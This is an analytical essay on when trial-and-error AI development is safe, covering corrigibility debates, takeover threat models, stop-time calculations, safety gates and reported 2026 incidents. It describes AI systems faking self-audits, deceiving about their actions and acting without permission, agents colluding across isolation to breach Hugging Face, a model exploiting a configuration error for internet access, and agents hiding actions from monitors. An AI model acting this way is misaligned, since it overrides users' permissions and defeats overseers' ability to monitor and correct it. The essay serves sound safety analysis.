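Max Harms has proposed making correctability an AI's only goal. He tests the idea in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a response to Wentworth's essay on the failures of trial and error. He imagines an AI called Yunna that can do the work of about a thousand brilliant people. Her developers have trained her on a huge collection of examples of correctable behaviour, some of them mistaken. They can read her reasoning, examine her internal workings and control how many copies of her run. Harms asks whether they could keep improving her until she is fully correctable.

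Harms goes through Wentworth's list and finds ways for each problem to occur. Yunna might suddenly become more capable. She might learn to play down a strange habit of thought without ever planning to hide it. She might help philosophers to define correctability and gradually persuade them to accept her own flawed version. He estimates a 25% chance that sudden jumps in capability lead to disaster, 50% for deception and 70% for confusion about what to aim for. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

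0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms describes this estimate as thinking out loud, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the three problems are independent. The chance of success could be as high as 30% if the same situations tend to cause all three problems, or zero if the problems tend to occur in different situations. He concludes that the plan would probably, though not certainly, fail, and he considers it reckless to try.

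Wentworth is sure it would fail. In his reply, he argues that training selects what an AI outputs, not how it thinks. If people reward Yunna for searching her own mind for problems, she may learn to write convincing reports of searches she never made. Harms compares her to an algebra student who might be cheating. A teacher can set harder questions, leave the room or ask for an essay, and each test the student passes is some evidence of real understanding. Wentworth answers that when people use something easy to observe as evidence of something hidden, they usually misunderstand how the two are related.

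Harms is right that such tests can provide evidence, as the checks for disguised faults showed. But Wentworth's objection is strongest for an AI like Yunna, the case that matters most, because nobody has yet compared a test result with such an AI's hidden motives. The exchange gives us reason not to call the plan impossible, but it doesn't make trial and error reasonable, since even Harms expects it to fail about nine times in ten.

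### Errors that correctability doesn't fix

An AI can also become hard to correct even if it never resists correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers how AIs that modify themselves may lose the capacity to learn from people. It distinguishes corrections that change the AI's behaviour generally from those that only patch a single case. For example, after a complaint about a deleted photo, an AI might learn to ask before deleting anything, or it might learn only to leave that photo alone. The paper suggests reserving part of the AI's capacity to learn for future corrections.

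People also have to define correctability for difficult cases. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that this requires working out human values, particularly when the AI makes powerful, long-term decisions. For example, an AI that advises a government will influence it by choosing which facts to mention first, and somebody has to decide when this becomes manipulation.

Finally, being able to correct an AI does not mean people can undo the harm it has already done. A perfectly obedient AI could design a dangerous virus by mistake, and the virus would keep spreading even if the AI stopped as soon as someone told it to. Trial and error with a correctable AI is therefore reasonable only if people notice its mistakes before the damage becomes irreversible.

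### A world that can contain any failure

If people could contain the damage from any failure, they could experiment freely with AIs that were neither well understood nor correctable. They might contain it with verified software, vaccines they can produce within days, and backup systems that work without AI. The remaining dangers would be failures of containment and harms too gradual to notice. But "any failure" includes an attack by an AI far more capable than the defenders. People could probably establish only that they can contain failures up to some level, so they would again have to keep their experiments within a safe range.

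*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows how much depends on whether people can undo a mistake. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back.

Let *O* be a sector's yearly output with the old technology and *N* its output with the new one. If there is a disaster, the new technology does damage *D* each year, which is at least as large as *N*. Let μ be the probability that the technology is disastrous, λ the yearly rate at which a disaster would then strike, and η the chance that the sector is stuck with it. The discount rate is ρ, and the two technologies grow at rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ. In a slightly simplified form, society should adopt the new technology in that sector if

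*N* − *O* > μλη [*O* ÷ (ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − *N*) ÷ (ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is this year's gain. The right side is the risk of getting stuck, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

Suppose *O* is 1, *N* is 1.2, *D* is 1.8, μλ is 1% a year, ρ is 5%, *g*ₒ is 1% and *g*ₙ is 3%. The bracket is then 25 + 30 = 55, so adoption is worthwhile only if η is below about 36%. If *g*ₙ rises to 4%, the bracket is 85 and η must be below about 24%. A faster-growing technology can therefore warrant more caution, because its damage would grow faster too. If η is zero, the right side is zero and the sector should adopt at once.

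The best plan in this model is to adopt the technology gradually. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one, and more sectors adopt it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, a 50% chance that this becomes clear within a year. After a year with no sign of disaster, the probability that it is disastrous falls to about 11%. But if an AI can hide the problem until it has more power, the probability is still 20% after that year.

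Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the technology equally fast however widely they use it. If people instead learn mainly by using it, waiting teaches them less. This weakens the case for delay when mistakes are reversible, but when mistakes are irreversible, learning through use puts more at risk.

### Can safety come first?

All of this assumes that people can solve safety before they have the capability, which may be impossible. To know that safeguards will work above the capability levels they have tested, developers need a theory of what changes at higher levels. They would then need proof again, but of something narrower. For example, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a safety layer meant to make an arbitrarily advanced AI correctable and proves that it works in a mathematical model of such agents, but the proof applies to a real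 AI only if that AI resembles the model.

Developers don't need a complete theory of intelligence, however. To go from 80 to 90 on the invented scale, they need good reason to believe that nothing between 80 and 95 will defeat their safeguards. This is a much smaller claim than saying nothing will ever defeat them, and developers can test part of it once they reach 90. A record of success at 80 isn't a good enough reason by itself.

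Another difficulty is that safety researchers may need a capable AI to study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to make moderate progress before AGI and much faster progress in the first weeks or months afterwards, when researchers can examine the real system. He expects progress to stay fairly fast for about a year and then slow. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

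Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, so he is willing to accept very large risks. If they can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%. Someone who also cared about future generations could demand much greater safety. His rates of progress are also assumptions.

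In one version of Bostrom's model, researchers test the AI repeatedly during the pause, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If its risk stayed the same, an AI with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, one with a 20% risk about half the time, and one with a 10% risk about 73% of the time. Such tests detect very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom therefore recommends deciding when to launch based on the test results rather than choosing a date in advance.

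If he is right about the research, safety can be solved after the capable AI exists, as long as it is solved before that AI has a chance to do unrecoverable harm. In his model, the AI can cause a catastrophe only once people launch it. Real researchers would also have to contain it while they studied it, so they would need safeguards that already worked on an AI that capable.

Competitors may not wait, so a developer who pauses for six months to extend the safe range may lose the lead to a rival four months behind. Conitzer worries that when an AI switches itself off, its developers might just strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the technology too fast if they don't bear all the damage. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could drive work into secret or less careful projects, or let hardware improve until AI capability jumps when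 the pause ends. If five developers each independently have a 90% chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

### When trial and error becomes reasonable

Trial and error is reasonable for an advanced AI when its developers can meet these conditions for each new version:

- They have identified which failures would be unrecoverable, including failures that need a combination of abilities.
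- The new version will stay inside the safe range even if the step is larger than planned and their measurements are too low.
- They have a reason to expect the safeguards to work at the new level, beyond the fact that they worked at the old one.
- They finish evaluating each version before building a stronger one, and they keep some tests out of training so that they can find disguised faults.
- The AI allows people to stop and change it, and corrections affect its behaviour beyond the cases that prompted them.
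- People can notice a mistake and limit its harm while recovery is still possible.
- Development stops when capability reaches the edge of the safe range, and rivals able to cross that edge stop too.

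## What counts as the decisive moment

A developer who repeats these checks for every new version has no single launch day. The advocate of proof warned in 2012 that this would make the milestone harder to define. Precautions have to be in place before the milestone, which is difficult if nobody can tell when it will come.

### The quarrel over launch day

Earlier in the thread, the sceptic had denied that there would be any "day before". The sceptic argued that machines overtake people one faculty at a time, and had already done so in arithmetic and memory, so historians would have no single date to record. Another reader expected historians to pick one anyway, perhaps the day a machine first passed the Turing test by conversing as well as a person. The advocate proposed a different milestone, the moment a team presses "run" on a design that eventually takes over the world. The advocate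 compared AI to "a rocket" rather than "a web site", because people may design it over many years but launch any particular version only once.

The sceptic was describing how abilities grow and the advocate was describing how a program starts, so they could both be right. The advocate agreed that almost everything around the launch would be gradual, from the research beforehand to the AI's self-improvement afterwards. Pressing "run" stands out only because of the rule that nobody may run the program until the proof is complete. The program can't harm anyone until it runs, and after that people depend on the proof.

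Trial and error has no clear line between building a system and running it, because developers run each version to learn how to build the next. If they build 100 versions, they launch 100 times, and the decisive launch may look like all the others.

The rule is also hard to apply to modern AI. Developers train a neural network by running it repeatedly and adjusting its parameters, so they can't finish it before running it. Everyone can recognise the first run in advance, but it is much too early to be decisive, because the parameters are still random and a language model produces gibberish. If the model becomes dangerous, it probably does so partway through training, on a day nobody thought of as a launch.

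The first release is just as easy to recognise, since the developer chooses the date, and it matters because many more people can then use or misuse the AI. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes carried out tasks without asking permission. Testing before release protected the public from these faults. But OpenAI had already trained and run the model, so a check just before release comes too late for an AI that could do its harm inside the company.

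### The first critical try

On the strictest view, the decisive moment is the first critical try, when a failure would be unrecoverable. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the periods on either side of it "before" and "after". People can survive and correct an AI that goes wrong before that moment but not after it, so whatever they learned earlier has to work the first time.

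In the list that MIRI published, Yudkowsky gives examples of AIs past the decisive threshold. One is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. Developers could test for parts of this, such as the hacking, but he adds that no authority can tell them which parts are crucial.

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that having a "first critical try" does not by itself imply much danger. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water gets only one try at finding out whether it contains a deadly poison, but nobody worries, because it almost certainly doesn't. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as they did with the moon landing, after practising in conditions that were similar enough and much less dangerous. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that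 people may not be able to practise this way with AI.

He ties the first critical try to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which an AI has if it would succeed in an attempt to kill or disempower all humans. From then on, people rely on the AI choosing not to do this, rather than being unable to. Several AIs might have this advantage together even if none has it alone, so he distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

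| Kind of advantage | What would lead to disaster | What might prevent AIs from gaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Coordinated | Several AIs agree to take over together | Relying less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stopping them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlated | Many AIs seek power within a short time, without any agreement | Very little, since they don't need to communicate |
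| Long-term correlated | Many AIs seek power over a longer time, without any agreement | Noticing and correcting each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever has a unilateral advantage. But the best defence against one superintelligent hacker may be other superintelligent AIs, so people might prevent a unilateral advantage by creating one that several AIs hold together.

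Repair time matters most for the two correlated kinds. Suppose AIs escape at random about once a year, and people can cope with one escape at a time but not two. If dealing with an escape takes a week, the chance that another begins during that week is about 2%. If it takes six months, the chance is about 39%. But AIs may not act at random. A war or natural disaster could give many of them a better chance at the same moment, as Carlsmith notes, and one visible attempt could encourage others.

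Even a unilateral advantage may not begin at a definite point, because a takeover attempt succeeds only with some probability. Suppose three successive versions of an AI would succeed in 1%, 20% and 60% of attempts, and each has a 5% chance of trying. The risks of a successful takeover are then 0.05%, 1% and 3%. The third version is the first that would probably succeed if it tried, but the second already exceeds a risk limit of 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues gave as an example. The date of the decisive moment therefore depends partly on how much risk people will accept.

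Some critics also object to the word "first" because they expect developers to have aligned many weaker AIs by then, which would make this the last try. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects several such objections, including Sam Marks's complaint that the phrase downplays what people can learn from non-critical tries. His complaint about emphasis is fair, but developers who have practised many times can still fail on the critical try.

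Carlsmith accepts that people won't necessarily know when a critical try is taking place. To predict one, they would have to know both what the AI can do and what the world can withstand. What the world can withstand can change without any new AI, for example when a country connects its power stations to the internet.

### The last chance to stop

People might instead look for the last moment at which they can still stop an AI. If something goes wrong suddenly, they are in time only if

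time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the failure is unrecoverable

OpenAI has given figures for some of these. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring raising a concern. If the concern is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that by November, OpenAI could cut off the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The whole process could therefore take just over an hour, with about 1% of that time spent stopping the AI.

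Suppose an AI needs 90 minutes to copy itself to computers that its developers can't reach. Staff who keep to these limits will stop it with almost half an hour to spare, provided the monitoring detects the copying at once. If the AI needs only 45 minutes, the staff may be 15 minutes too late, however quickly the switch works.

The monitoring may also miss some of what agents do. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

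When an AI spreads gradually, people may lose the will to stop it before they lose the ability. A commenter on Carlsmith's post describes a critical try as the start of a risky new process that people are unlikely to stop, either because they can't or because they won't. For example, a hospital can switch off an AI that schedules operations while it still has staff who know how to schedule them. Once those staff have left, the hospital could still switch off the AI, but it would have to cancel operations. Nobody would notice when this change happened. The hospital could check whether it can still manage without the AI by turning it off for a day every few months.

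A single mistake doesn't have to be decisive as long as people can still stop an AI and repair it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* aims to preserve that ability, and compares safeguards to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. It proposes that developers give priority to building and testing ways to change course in case they turn out to have built a misaligned AI. This works only if they discover the misalignment before their last chance to stop the AI.

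### Several gates instead of one

Developers don't need to know exactly when the first critical try will come if they can stop well before it. They can divide development with *gates*, points they may pass only after meeting a safety condition. Pressing "run" was a gate with one very demanding condition, a proof that the AI would be safe from then on. With several gates, developers can ask at each one only whether it is safe to continue to the next.

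METR introduced the idea of company policies for frontier AI safety in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early policies, which typically called for evaluations during training, before release and after it. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to set *trigger points* for lighter evaluations, such as a certain amount of training computation or a new group of users. Developers must complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

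OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) based its safeguard requirements on what a model can do. OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model that reached "High" capability, meaning that it could make existing routes to severe harm more effective. For a model that reached "Critical" capability, which could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, OpenAI also needed safeguards during development.

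A gate works only if developers set its conditions before they reach it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It released its first model with third-level protections in May 2025. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, its policy at the time gave capability thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed tests for warning signs it had promised. Anthropic replied that a later revision had replaced the 2023 policy. Revising a policy can be sensible, but a company that sets the conditions only when it reaches the gate can choose ones its model already meets.

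Gates must also be close enough together that an AI can't go from harmless to uncontrollable between one and the next. This is the same requirement as keeping each step inside the safe range.

### How the gate moved earlier in 2026

Many of the formal requirements still applied mainly to release. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The framework covered released models, and covered internal models only in some cases, where they might get around human oversight.

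In July 2026, AI agents did harm before reaching that gate. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability when they broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to find out how the test would score them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* adds that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

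People recovered from the attack on Hugging Face, so it wasn't a critical try. But evaluations are supposed to show whether an AI is safe enough for the next stage, and this evaluation itself caused the damage. Developers therefore need a safety check before they test a dangerous ability, as well as after. The attack also makes the coordinated kind of advantage that Carlsmith describes less hypothetical. The agents were far too weak to take over the world, but they cooperated despite their developer's attempt to isolate them.

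In August, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. On 20 September, a model still in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

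On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines under which a company would have to make a safety case before a major run of reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deploying a system, but OpenAI's guidelines call for one before there is a system to deploy.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* says several senior managers would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

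According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also track whether models recognise they are in a test and set limits beyond which the run can't go ahead. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doesn't claim it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out earlier training, internal use and release.

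A safety case for a training run can't use the best evidence, tests of the model itself, because that model doesn't exist yet. Developers can study smaller models and earlier versions, but they need a reason to expect the results to carry over. Otherwise they have to rely on containment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it can't yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models also keep trying to escape from the training environment. Before training resumed on 1 October, such teams had found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. This is good evidence that the environment can hold today's models, but weaker evidence that it will hold a stronger model from the next run.

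Since then, both companies have described further gates. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before release. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). It will also wait 14 days before it lets a newly trained model help build more advanced ones.

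This last gate is well placed, because a misaligned model could pass its faults on to its successors, but it lasts only two weeks. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it grows by only about 8% in 14 days, so the company gives up little by waiting. Two weeks may also be too short to reveal a fault that appears only after weeks of work.

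### Who could certify the next step?

If people solve safety first, the milestone becomes the date when someone shows that the safe range covers the next step. People can recognise this date in advance, unlike the first critical try, because it comes only when they complete a check.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose something close to this idea. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model reliably. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the plan to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to agree in advance on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

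To locate the thresholds, OpenAI would combine other evaluations with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* fragments of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

For example, if the model gives the first of two fragments a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

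Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute at any point in training, so it is a convenient trigger for further tests, but it is much less suitable as proof that a model is inside the safe range. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI has published its own figures but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

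Someone also has to judge the evidence. A company's own managers know the most about its models, and letting any one of them veto a run is better than deciding by majority vote. If each of three managers has a 70% chance of noticing a serious flaw, and they judge independently, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will notice it. But they read the same document and work for a company that wants the run to go ahead, so they may all miss the same flaw.

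Outside evaluators have less reason to approve a run. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with evaluators who have access much like an employee's. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI shows why such access is useful, since they found weaknesses that outsiders without it could hardly have seen. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. A certifier would have to verify fixes as well as find weaknesses.

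Evaluators also need someone to act on their findings, and Amodei wants legislation for this. Under the legislation, as Mathur describes it in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Regulators would have the authority that evaluators lack, though they would depend on others for much of the technical knowledge.

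Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. It would have plenty of technical knowledge and could set the same conditions for all three companies, so each would lose less by being cautious. But it would be judging the companies that founded it. Zvi argues in another post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. If he is right, a body that agreed on those standards would make development more orderly without making it safe.

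The most credible arrangement would combine a developer's safety case, evaluators who can inspect the company, and a regulator who can stop the run. They could certify fairly narrow claims, such as that the developer finished the required tests, that a particular group of attackers failed to defeat the safeguards, or that staff can stop a run within a stated time. Nobody yet knows how to certify the top of the safe range for an AI more capable than any that exists. Until someone does, a certifier should be able to answer "we don't know", and the developer should have to treat that as a refusal.
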